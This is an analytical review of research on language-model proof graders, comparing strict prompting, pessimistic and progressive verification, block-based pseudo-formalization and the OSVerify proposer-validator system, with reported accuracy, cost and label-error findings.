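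On a second exam, in machine learning, the same strict opening made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. Fifteen of the 17 had given too many points with the neutral prompt, and the strict opening partly offset this. More generous models tended to benefit more (the correlation between a model's initial bias and the change in its error was −0.73). On the first exam, where no model had been very generous, none improved. GIMO fits the same pattern, since it worsened gpt-oss-120b's grading far more than that of the two more lenient graders.

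#### When the verdict ignores the objections

A strict rule can change a grader's verdict without changing what the grader finds in the student's work. Habibullah and colleagues read two models' explanations for scores of zero. In 20% of one model's cases and 43% of the other's, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned.

Gonzalez and colleagues found the opposite with university-level proofs. Their graders often described a substantial flaw and still passed the proof or scored it too high. Switching from a graded scale to strict pass/fail grading didn't eliminate this leniency, and Llama 4 Maverick continued to accept many proofs that the experts had rejected. When a grader has already found the flaw, a clearer rule for how flaws should affect the verdict might help more than an instruction to search harder.

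Asking for every error may not be enough either. *RefGrader* (2025) prompted a model to analyze a proof step by step, find all of its errors and then award a score from 0 to 7. The model still tended to give too many points to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4.

#### The presumption of error

None of these proof-grading experiments changes only the presumption of error. Extreme Skeptic combines it with seven conditions for acceptance and a rule that any doubt means rejection, so the presumption's effect can't be separated from theirs.

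MABGrader, the system Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) present in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, asks a model to defend each possible score from 0 to 7 for the same proof, so that the grader isn't committed to a single presumption. The model then rates how fair each score is, from 1 to 5. After rating every score once, it spends the remaining rounds on scores that have done well so far or that it has seldom examined. The model therefore has to weigh a serious case for full marks and a serious case for failure, whether the proof is correct or flawed.

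Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader reduced grading error by 14% compared with ProofGrader. Their human-made test set has only 48 solutions to six problems, and each solution contains either errors that the researchers planted or no errors. MABGrader also examines each proof many times, so the gain could come from the additional readings as easily as from the balanced presumption.

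## Does checking many times, or piece by piece, give a better balance?

Checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check reports an error catches more flaws, but it also rejects more correct proofs. In published tests, the gain has outweighed the loss for graders that were too lenient. Checking a proof in pieces can give a similar gain with less computation, as long as the grader is still given the whole argument. It is uncertain how many correct proofs these graders reject, because some of the rejected proofs that experts had judged correct do contain errors.

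### Why a majority vote hardly helps

Suppose one check accepts a correct proof with probability 0.95 and catches the flaw in a flawed proof with probability 0.4. A majority vote over many such checks catches fewer flawed proofs than a single check does, because voting makes the grader's more frequent verdict even more likely, and for a flawed proof that verdict is "correct". If the checks are independent and rejection takes five votes out of eight, the vote catches only 17% of the flawed proofs.

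Pessimistic verification rejects the proof if even one check reports an error. With n independent checks, the two rates become

TPR = 0.95ⁿ

TNR = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Eight checks therefore catch 98% of flawed proofs but accept only 66% of correct ones.

In practice, repeated checks are correlated because the same model reads the same proof each time. It tends to miss the same subtle flaws and misread the same unfamiliar conventions. If it always gave the same verdict, eight checks would provide no more information than one.

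A less extreme example shows the effect of correlation. Suppose half of the flawed proofs have an obvious flaw, which each check has a 70% chance of catching, and the other half have a subtle flaw, which each check has a 10% chance of catching. For nine in ten correct proofs, each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and for the rest the chance is 41%. A single check still accepts 95% of correct proofs and catches 40% of flawed ones on average, but combining eight checks now gives a different result.

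| Rule for rejecting a proof | TPR, independent checks | TNR, independent checks | TPR, correlated checks | TNR, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one objection | 95% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Any of eight checks objects | 66% | 98% | 83% | 78% |
| At least two of eight object | 94% | 89% | 91% | 59% |
| At least five of eight object | almost 100% | 17% | 98% | 40% |

The pessimistic rule rejects fewer correct proofs and catches fewer flawed ones when the checks are correlated than when they are independent. Correlation also changes which rule is best. Requiring two objections to reject a proof works much better than requiring one if the checks are independent, but in the correlated example it misses too many subtle flaws.

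The majority vote leaves the TNR at 40% in the correlated example, and researchers see similar results in practice. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority vote barely changed a grader's performance however many checks it included, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as checks were added. The vote in Naik and colleagues' mixture did help, but its runs used different prompts.

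### Whole proofs, chunks and halves

Huang and colleagues tested three forms of pessimistic verification.

A simple way to check a proof repeatedly is to give the whole proof to the grader n times with the same prompt and reject it if any run reports an error. Many systems that write and check proofs do something like this, sometimes with 64 checks per proof.

The vertical form cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines and runs one check on each. The grader receives the problem and the complete proof but must look for errors only in its assigned chunk, so each line gets close attention once. This wastes checks on a proof with an obvious error, since a single reading of the whole would be enough to reject it.

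The progressive form checks the whole proof first. If that check finds no error, the system cuts the proof in half and checks each half, then checks the quarters, and so on for up to n rounds. It stops as soon as a round finds an error, and it doesn't cut pieces below a minimum length of k lines. With three rounds and a six-line minimum, a 24-line proof in which no error is found gets one check of the whole, two of 12 lines and four of six lines. At most, n rounds need 2ⁿ − 1 checks.

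The added strictness comes mostly from the number of chances the grader has to object, since the prompts are not especially harsh. They tell the grader to pass a proof or chunk whose only faults are minor and easy to fix, and to reject one with a critical error.

### Gains and costs

The tests used IMO-GradingBench, Hard2Verify and QiuZhen-Bench. Those on IMO-GradingBench counted only 7-point solutions as correct and usually used a subset of 300 solutions. QiuZhen-Bench draws on 1,054 problems from a university contest and doctoral qualifying exams. Language models wrote its proofs and GPT-5 labeled them, so results on it measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with experts.

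The table shows how progressive verification, with up to three rounds and a six-line minimum, changed GPT-5-mini's results on IMO-GradingBench. The single-check TNRs are calculated from the other published figures.

| Solutions | Method | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Single check | 91.7% | 66% | 76.8 |
| | Progressive | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.3 |
| Subset of 300 | Single check | 92.3% | 68% | 78.0 |
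| | Progressive | 85.7% | 84.2% | 84.9 |

With progressive verification, GPT-5-mini caught about 15 more of every 100 flawed proofs on the full set, but it also rejected about 7 more of every 100 correct ones. Much of this change could come from a stricter cutoff, because d′, which measures how well a grader separates correct proofs from flawed ones, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9. With a d′ of 1.8, a grader whose cutoff made it catch flawed proofs and accept correct ones at equal rates would already have a Balanced F1 of about 82. By this rough measure, progressive verification mainly corrected GPT-5-mini's leniency and made it only slightly better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

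The other models followed a similar pattern. With a single check, strong and weak models accepted similar shares of correct proofs and differed mainly in how many flawed ones they caught. Progressive verification raised the true negative rate (TNR) and Balanced F1 of most models. Weaker models gained more, but their acceptance of correct proofs also fell more.

Huang and colleagues measured cost in equivalent output tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the measure gives input tokens less weight because they are cheaper.

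| Grader | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Single check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| | Progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Single check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| | Progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

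For GPT-5-mini, progressive verification used a fifth as much compute as 12 full checks and scored slightly lower. For Qwen3-30B, it used a little over a quarter as much and scored slightly higher. Much of the saving comes from stopping early on flawed proofs, which make up about three quarters of IMO-GradingBench under the 7-point rule. A correct proof goes through every round, so the saving would be smaller on a collection with more correct proofs.

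The 12-check result also shows that the checks are strongly correlated. If GPT-5-mini's checks were independent, a single-check TPR of 92.3% would fall to 38% after 12 checks, and Balanced F1 could not exceed about 0.55. The actual Balanced F1 of 0.87 means the grader still accepted at least 76% of the correct proofs. The eight-pass stage of Kong and colleagues' own verifier caused a similarly small loss, lowering the TPR from 81.4% to 79.4% while raising the TNR from 77.0% to 85.0%.

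Simple and progressive verification also improved GPT-5-mini more per token than raising its reasoning setting did. This result qualifies Pandit and colleagues' suggestion, based on a test of majority voting, that several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

### When the expert label is wrong

Huang and colleagues read some of the false rejections that progressive verification produced on IMO-GradingBench and sorted the graders' objections into three groups. An objection was critical if the grader had found an error, or a skipped step that is hard to fill in, that affects the whole proof. It was minor if the grader had found a typo or an easily repaired slip. The rest were nonsense, usually because the grader had misunderstood something.

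| Grader | Cases read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If these judgments are right, the measured false-rejection rates of the stronger graders are much too high. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs labeled correct. If the 20 cases are typical, half of those rejected proofs have a critical error and should have been labeled flawed. GPT-5-mini's false-rejection rate would then be about 8%, or about 3% if only nonsense objections count as mistakes. Other false-rejection rates measured on IMO-GradingBench, including those from Naik and colleagues, may be too high for the same reason.

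Huang and colleagues defend the pessimistic rule partly by arguing that models usually have sound reasons when they report an error. But by their own count, 18 of Qwen3-30B's 20 objections were nonsense. The rule still raised the model's Balanced F1, so the extra errors it caught outweighed its false alarms on this test. However, those objections would be of little use to someone trying to revise a proof.

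#### Errors that can be checked

In some of the published examples, the label is almost certainly wrong. One problem requires a proof that two polynomials P and Q exist with a certain relation between them, where Q has degree at least 2. The proof uses a Q of degree 1. It received a human score of 7 out of 7, but Qwen3-30B identified the violation.

Another proof concerns perfect powers, which are whole numbers raised to a power of at least 2, such as 8, 9 and 27. It includes the false claim that, from some point on, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. Every cube that isn't a square does, as 27 lies between 25 and 36. The mistake comes from assuming that an interval shorter than 1 can't contain a whole number. GPT-5-mini objected to that inference in a proof that had received full marks.

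A third example is harder to classify. A proof constructs its polynomials with a constant of −1 where the argument needs +3, so the final polynomials don't satisfy the equation. Changing the constant to +3 fixes the proof. GPT-5-mini called the mistake a fatal error, while Huang and colleagues called it a typo.

#### How far to trust the review

Huang and colleagues reviewed their own method's output and read each objection before deciding whether the label was wrong. Experts who didn't know which verdict came from the grader would give stronger evidence. The review also covered only proofs that the experts passed and the grader rejected. Correcting labels in that group can only improve the grader's scores. Some proofs that both the experts and the grader accepted may also be flawed, and finding those would increase the grader's count of false acceptances.

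The reviewers made at least one mistake in the other direction. In a problem about 120 students, a function f takes any group of students to the set of everyone whom at least one of them loves. The rest of the proof relies on the claim that if f takes a certain group to itself, then each student in the group loves exactly one person. Qwen3-30B correctly objected that this doesn't follow. If every student loves every student, f takes the whole school to itself, but each student loves 120 people. Huang and colleagues still call the proof correct and say that the model misunderstood f.

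The total number of label errors therefore remains uncertain, but the polynomial and perfect-power examples show that a proof labeled 7 points on IMO-GradingBench can still be wrong. As graders improve, a larger share of their disagreements with the experts will come from the experts' mistakes, so small differences between the best graders will mean less.

### Problem-solving runs

Because the labels were doubtful, Huang and colleagues also tested whether pessimistic verification helps a model solve problems. The model writes a proof, a grader checks it, and the model revises it in response to any error found. This repeats until the grader accepts the proof.

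Researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six 2025 IMO problems and graded the final proofs by hand with a marking scheme.

| | No checking | 12 whole-proof checks | Progressive, up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
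| Tokens | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

Progressive verification scored five points higher than repeated whole-proof checks and used a quarter fewer tokens. Four of those five points came from one problem, so another run could easily reverse their ranking. Both methods gained most of their lead over the unchecked model on problem 3, and both scored lower than it on problem 5.

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 models on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 competition problems chosen to be harder than a typical Olympiad problem, and repeated each setting three times. Accuracy rose over successive revisions under every checking method, and progressive verification reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens. Some revisions turned a correct solution into a wrong one. The researchers graded only the final answers, so the experiment shows that repeated checking and revising leads to more correct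 answers, but not how often the proofs behind them are sound.

### Sun's step-by-step test

Progressive verification cuts a proof by counting lines, which can separate a claim from its justification. Sun's system divides the proof into logical steps instead. The grader must expand each step and list what it relies on, sorted into earlier statements from the proof, outside results, and routine background facts. The system can split a step that contains several claims, and it rejects the proof if five attempts in a row make no progress on the remaining steps.

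The list of outside results is meant to expose false claims that sound like standard theorems. One flawed proof in the test relies on the rule that the Euler characteristic, a number that summarizes the shape of a space, doubles when one space covers another twice. The proof applies this rule to infinite spaces, where it can fail. The rule stands out when the grader has to find a source for it, but is otherwise easy to take for common knowledge in a fluent proof.

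Sun tested the system on 21 proofs written by AI systems for FirstProof, a set of research questions contributed by mathematicians. Experts had judged 11 proofs valid and 10 invalid. A rejection counted as correct only if the grader also identified a faulty step. The comparison included a single prompt to GPT-5.4, a strict prompt to the same model running in OpenAI's Codex agent, and a simpler sentence-by-sentence check without the lists of dependencies. The table gives averages over three runs.

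| Grader | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's full system | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full system accepted no invalid proofs, which was its main aim. It rejected one more invalid proof than the sentence-by-sentence check but accepted one fewer valid proof, so the two methods judged the same number of proofs correctly. With so few proofs, the results don't show that the lists of dependencies improved the grader's judgment beyond what close reading did. Both piecewise methods did somewhat better than the two whole-proof methods.

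Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all 21 proofs correctly when asked simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. He suspects that the model had seen FirstProof material in training, in which case its score is weak evidence that the prompt works. Otherwise, this simple prompt did better than the elaborate system.

The system's three false rejections all involved unstated conventions. One was of the proof about Lie groups, and the other two were of proofs about a statistical method that requires a table of numbers to be "positive semi-definite". Such a table can have zeros on its diagonal, which would break an argument that divides by the diagonal entries, but specialists assume that the tables used in this method have no such zeros. When Sun gave the system the missing assumption for the Lie group proof, along with a reference solution, it raised two objections, withdrew them after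 further checking and accepted the proof.

### Self-contained blocks

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by researchers at Stanford University, goes further and rewrites the proof before checking it. The aim is to borrow the modular structure of a formal proof while staying in ordinary language. The method has five stages:

1. A language model turns the proof into blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and no two blocks may depend on each other in a circle.
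2. The model compares the blocks with the original proof and corrects any that have changed its meaning.
3. A grader checks each block separately. It may assume that the earlier results used in the block are true, but it must confirm that their conditions hold.
4. Another call to the model, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof and discards those caused by the rewriting.
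5. The system repeats the process several times and combines the results pessimistically.

In one Olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma relies on the stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. In the rewritten version, the result and the lemma that misuses it appear side by side, and the grader detects the difference.

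On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the method found about 90% of the wrong steps, much the same as a direct prompt repeated eight times, but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, it caught more of the flawed ones, but the share of its rejections that were justified wasn't consistently higher. That share is also a poor measure of false rejections here, because 158 of the 200 proofs are flawed. A grader that rejected all of those and half of the 42 correct ones would still be right in 88% of its rejections.

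#### Errors in published papers

The same researchers built ArxivMathGradingBench from online mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction to a lemma, theorem or proposition. The grader reads the uncorrected version and lists where it finds errors. The main text describes 100 papers with 109 known errors, but an appendix gives the final number of papers as 35.

The block method found more of the known errors than a direct prompt and raised fewer objections that matched none of the authors' corrections. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both also raised several unmatched objections per paper. Some of these may be correct, since authors disclose only the mistakes they know about and choose to mention. Every paper in the collection has a known error, so the collection can't be used to measure how often a grader would reject a correct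 paper.

A smaller collection, FirstProofGradingBench, uses detailed referee reports on 16 AI-written proofs of research questions. Thirteen of the proofs contain errors, 24 in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of these errors and the direct prompt found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were justified, according to a language model that compared them with the referees' notes. More runs raised the block method's share to 71% but hardly changed the direct prompt's. On these proofs, a model that missed an error once usually missed it again. With only three correct proofs, the collection provides almost no evidence about false rejections.

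#### What a piece loses without its context

A step can look wrong in isolation because its justification is elsewhere, such as in a definition on the first page or an assumption that holds only in the current case. The Stanford researchers tested this on Hard2Verify by checking each original step in a separate call. When given only the problem and the step, the grader found fewer of the wrong steps, and fewer of its objections were correct, than when it was also given the rest of the solution. Part of the difference comes from Hard2Verify's labels, which mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error. A grader can't detect these inherited errors without the earlier steps.

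Separate checks were still inefficient when the grader could see the full solution. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as one direct reading of the whole solution. When the grader instead read the complete rewritten proof in a single call, it still did better than with the original. Stating each assumption and conclusion explicitly therefore seems to help even without separate checks.

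The calibrator mattered most. When it had to accept every objection to a block as real, the whole method did worse than the direct prompt. Many objections that seemed reasonable within a block turned out to be unfounded when checked against the original proof.

Sun's system made a similar mistake on a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of its claim and derives something impossible. In nine of ten extra runs, the system rejected a flawed proof of this kind and correctly identified the flawed step. But its stated reason was that the step contradicted earlier statements, which a step in such a proof eventually should do. Sun calls this ground for rejection unreasonable. The system could just as easily have rejected a valid proof for the same reason.

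## Can a second check remove invented and trivial objections?

A second check that reviews each objection before it counts can remove many invented and trivial ones. In the most detailed test, it let graders catch more flawed proofs without exceeding a fixed limit on false rejections, but that test used small collections and deliberately weak models. A second check can't catch an error that the first grader missed, and it needs a rule for which real errors are serious enough to reject a proof.

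### Why one objection is easier to judge than a whole proof

Judging an objection takes less work than finding an error, because the grader only has to examine one claim rather than every step of a proof and everything the proof leaves out. For example, the proof about the circle never shows that a shortest curve exists. A reader can easily miss that gap but can quickly confirm it once someone points it out. A second reader could just as quickly dismiss an objection to an imaginary mistake, or decide that the proof's sign slip is harmless.

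*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system built on this idea. The paper cites earlier experiments in which language models often failed to find a reasoning error but could correct it when given its location.

They also compared how well gpt-oss-120b judges whole solutions and individual objections, using FirstProof-Eval, a collection of 94 human-labeled solutions to 20 research questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual objections.

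The two figures measure somewhat different things. The first uses human labels for solutions, while the second uses labels that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, gave to objections. The second also leaves out errors that nobody raised as objections. It supports the claim that a stated objection is easier to judge, but a full system has to find the objections too. Results on whole proofs are a better guide to how much the second check helps.

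### How OSVerify works

The first part of OSVerify, the proposer, looks for errors at several scales. It reads the whole solution, then has the model split the text in two at a suitable point, and splits each half again. The standard two rounds of splitting give up to seven readings: one of the whole, two of the halves and four of the quarters. The proposer always receives the complete solution, so it can see definitions and assumptions outside the part it is examining. It may object that the solution fails to answer the question only when it is examining the whole, because a fragment will look incomplete.

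The prompt tells the proposer to lean toward raising an objection when an important step lacks a justification, since the second part will check the objection. But each objection must quote the text, explain why the step fails, and trace the effect on the conclusion. The prompt also tells the proposer to leave out typos and routine algebra.

The second part, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one objection. It gives the objection one of three labels:

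- "Not real" means that the objection is mistaken, misreads the proof or can't be confirmed.
- "Minor" means that the error exists but isn't a reason to reject the proof.
- "Substantial" means that the error is a valid reason to reject it.

The validator's prompt states that wrongly failing a proof is worse than missing an error. If an objection relies on a counterexample, the validator must check that the example satisfies every assumption of the claim it is supposed to refute, because invented objections often look convincing by citing an example that doesn't.

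The validator checks each objection 16 times, and the objection's score is the share of checks in which the validator judges it substantial. The proof's score is the highest score among its objections, or zero if it has none. OSVerify rejects the proof if its score reaches a chosen cutoff. For example, if the validator judges three objections substantial in 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 checks, the proof's score is 15/16.

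One confirmed objection is enough to reject a proof, so the validator must very rarely confirm unfounded ones. On Hard2Verify, the proposer raised about 3.4 objections per solution. If a correct proof drew three unfounded objections and the validator independently confirmed each with probability 2%, it would reject about 6% of such proofs.

#### The rule for "minor"

Whether an error matters depends on the standard of rigor, so Nie and colleagues give the validator a different policy for each collection. For Hard2Verify, a missing argument is substantial if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it. For FirstProof-Eval, the same omission can be minor, because that collection accepts expert-level sketches. In that collection, the validator must pass a sketch that states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless the validator can show that the route fails.

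Almost all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false rejections on VerifierBench came from over-strict objections, many of which would be real under one grading policy and trivial under another. A second check can apply a policy more consistently than a single reading of the whole proof, but it can't determine which policy is right. The whole-solution graders in these experiments received the same policies as OSVerify, so the policies alone don't explain OSVerify's lead.

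### Capping false rejections

Nie and colleagues argue that overall accuracy is the wrong goal for research problems, where correct proofs are rare and discarding one could lose a discovery. They instead set a maximum false-rejection rate and try to catch as many flawed proofs as possible within it:

maximize TNR, subject to FNR ≤ τ

FNR is their symbol for the false-rejection rate, and τ is the cap. A rejection is final, but any proof that passes still goes to a human expert, so they call the approach one-sided verification.

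The expert's workload then depends on how many flawed proofs get through. If p is the share of correct proofs in the pile, the number of proofs an expert must read for each correct one that the grader keeps is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 counts the correct proof, and the fraction is the number of flawed proofs the grader passes for each correct one it keeps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct and the false-rejection rate is 5%. The grader keeps 47.5 correct proofs on average. If it catches 38.4% of the 950 flawed proofs, it passes about 585 of them, or 12.3 for each correct proof it keeps. The expert therefore reads 13.3 proofs for each correct one.

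The 38.4% TNR comes from a vote among 16 gpt-oss-120b readings on Putnam100, a set of Putnam solutions. With the same model and a 5% cap on false rejections, OSVerify reached 70.4%, and a version with a trained validator reached 89.6%. The table shows the expert's workload at these three rates if the actual false-rejection rate is 5%.

| Share of correct proofs | No grader | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
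|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 65.2 | 31.8 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The savings are largest when correct proofs are rare. However, the formula treats every proof as the same amount of work. The flawed proofs that survive two checks are probably more convincing, so an expert may need longer to find their errors.

### Results under the cap

Nie and colleagues tested two models on three collections but trained a validator only for gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of flawed proofs caught under a 5% cap on false rejections.

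| Collection | Correct / flawed | Model | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | |
| Hard2Verify | 37 / 163 | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 / 59 | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | |

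OSVerify beat the vote in every comparison. With gpt-oss-120b, it reduced the number of flawed proofs left for an expert by 46% on average, and the trained validator raised this to 57%. The advantage was small for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where the vote already caught most flawed proofs.

More votes on the whole proof wouldn't have closed the gap, since gpt-oss-120b's TNR on Putnam100 stayed at about 40% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64. Pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any reading produces an objection, exceeded even a 10% cap on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with both models. Filtering the objections first matters a great deal under a cap this strict.

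OSVerify uses a lot of tokens. On Hard2Verify with gpt-oss-120b, it used about 187,000 per solution, almost half of them for the validator. But it did better than voting with the same token budget. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and a 5% cap, voting caught 41% of flawed proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%. The last two figures are higher than those in the table because the researchers chose the best number of splits and votes for that budget.

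#### The proposer sets the ceiling

The trained validator didn't help on Hard2Verify because, according to Nie and colleagues, the untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every flawed solution where the proposer had found one. The remaining 15% or so of flawed solutions got through because the proposer had raised no usable objection, and a better validator couldn't change that.

Searching for errors with the self-contained blocks of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, while keeping the original validator, raised the TNR on Hard2Verify to 94.4% under the same cap on false rejections. Voting on the block method's verdicts gave 89.6%. When no false rejections were allowed, voting had no usable cutoff, but the system with the validator still caught 92.6% of flawed solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization* also reports that its final review of objections mattered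 most, so both papers found this step valuable.

#### How the validator learned

Nie and colleagues trained the validator by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The validator received a reward of 1 if it correctly decided whether an objection justified rejection, and 0 otherwise. It didn't have to distinguish "not real" from "minor", because neither is a reason to reject.

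The training set had 1,687 objections. The researchers labeled every objection to a correct proof as no reason to reject the proof. An objection to a flawed proof might still be wrong, so they had an untrained validator judge it five times with access to the reference answer, and used it as an example of a substantial error only if at least three judgments agreed that it was one. Without this screening, the trained validator's true negative rate under a 5% cap was 4.8 points lower on Putnam100 and 2.3 points lower on FirstProof-Eval.

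Training had its largest effect when no false rejections were allowed. Under that limit, the untrained version of OSVerify could not reject any solutions on Putnam100, because at least one correct solution always drew an objection that the validator called substantial in all 16 readings. The trained version caught 85.8% of flawed solutions without rejecting a correct one.

### How far to trust the gains

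The main results use the cutoff that works best on the same proofs used to compute the score. In practice, the labels of new proofs are unknown, so the cutoff has to be set using other data. Nie and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, setting the cutoff with 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems and aiming for 90% confidence that the false-rejection rate would stay within the cap.

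| Cap | Method | Correct solutions rejected, of 50 | Flawed solutions caught, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Vote of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 | 45 (77.6%) |
| 10% | Vote of 16 | 1 | 17 (29.3%) |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 | 47 (81.0%) |

OSVerify kept its gain in this test. The vote became useless under the 5% cap because it unanimously rejected at least two of the 100 correct solutions, so even the strictest cutoff would have rejected them. The confidence level applies only to new proofs that resemble the 100 used to set the cutoff.

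A more serious weakness of Putnam100 is that its correct proofs are official solutions, while its flawed ones all came from language models. A grader might therefore tell them apart partly by style, as the crude rule about hyphens did on another test set. The collection also excludes errors too subtle for GPT-5.5 to catch, because it includes only flawed solutions that GPT-5.5 recognized as flawed when given the official solution and that human experts then confirmed.

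Style could particularly help the trained validator. Of the 903 training objections that didn't justify rejection, 774 concerned Putnam solutions, so the validator may have learned in part to trust proofs written like official ones. Training added 19 points on Putnam100, 4 on FirstProof-Eval and nothing on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the flawed proofs. A style effect could explain this pattern, but so could a simpler account in which training helps most on familiar kinds of problem, together with the ceiling on Hard2Verify. The untrained version's lead over voting on Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval is better evidence that the second check itself helps.

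Nie and colleagues chose models weaker than the current best to imitate problems that exceed a grader's ability. This is a reasonable stand-in, but a weak model on a competition problem may not fail the same way as a strong model on a research problem. The tests don't show how much a frontier grader would gain.

#### Labels under a tight cap

A strict cap on false rejections also makes wrong labels more damaging. Nie and colleagues reexamined Hard2Verify and relabeled five of the 42 solutions marked correct as flawed, and a human expert confirmed the changes. A grader that rightly rejected all five would have had a false-rejection rate of 12% under the old labels and failed even a 10% cap.

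One of the five concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claims that every internal cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. A square cut horizontally through the middle, with only its bottom half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut ends on the upper rectangle's side, where only the two lower pieces have a corner, so no three pieces share a corner, but the pieces aren't parallel strips. The rest of the solution depends on the strips, yet the original annotation had passed it.

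Of the other four solutions, one treats an upper bound as an exact value and another relies on a theorem that doesn't exist. These are specific errors that a reader can confirm, like the false claims about perfect powers that Huang and colleagues found in proofs that had received full marks.

### Who confirmed the research results?

Nie and colleagues also applied OSVerify, this time with frontier models, to 11 recent OpenAI mathematics preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. They report that it found real mistakes in all 11. The main conclusions still held after revision.

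The OSVerify paper attributes the confirmation to unnamed "human experts". Its abstract says that original authors confirmed errors, but this refers to errors in published papers. The paper also says that authors revised submitted and published work in response. It doesn't report how many of OSVerify's objections were unfounded, a figure needed to judge the second check.

For comparison, *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests a GPT-5-based checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI papers, including errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts reviewed 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at one 2025 conference. Finding at least one real mistake in each of 11 long papers is therefore less surprising than it sounds, although errors in research proofs are usually harder to find than errors in tables.

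#### Three Langlands results

The other claim concerns three open statements in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with geometry and symmetry. Rethlas, an open-source problem-solving system, wrote the proofs, and OSVerify judged its attempts along the way. Nie and colleagues say human experts confirmed all three.

The third result, which has the clearest public record, describes what changes when two neighboring operations swap order. Shurui Liu and Zeyu Wang had conjectured the relation and proved it only under extra conditions, including that the curve doesn't have genus one. Liu's *Automorphic commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* (2026) removes those conditions. He writes that he verified the machine-generated proof himself, reorganized it and rewrote parts, and he thanks Wang for feedback on the manuscript.

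Liu is also a co-author of the OSVerify paper and worked on Rethlas. He is unusually well qualified to check the proof because he is one of the two people who posed the conjecture, but he isn't independent of the system. The paper is under review at a journal. The first two results are in a separate preprint that lists Liu as a contributor. In his own paper, he says only that one of them, a flatness property, "is claimed" in that preprint.

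Even if all three proofs are correct, they show little about OSVerify's error rates, because Nie and colleagues don't say how many flawed attempts it rejected or passed before passing these three. A more direct example comes from a paper on the Manin constant that proves a number theory conjecture more than 50 years old. OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier draft that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Liu also co-wrote that paper.

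### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

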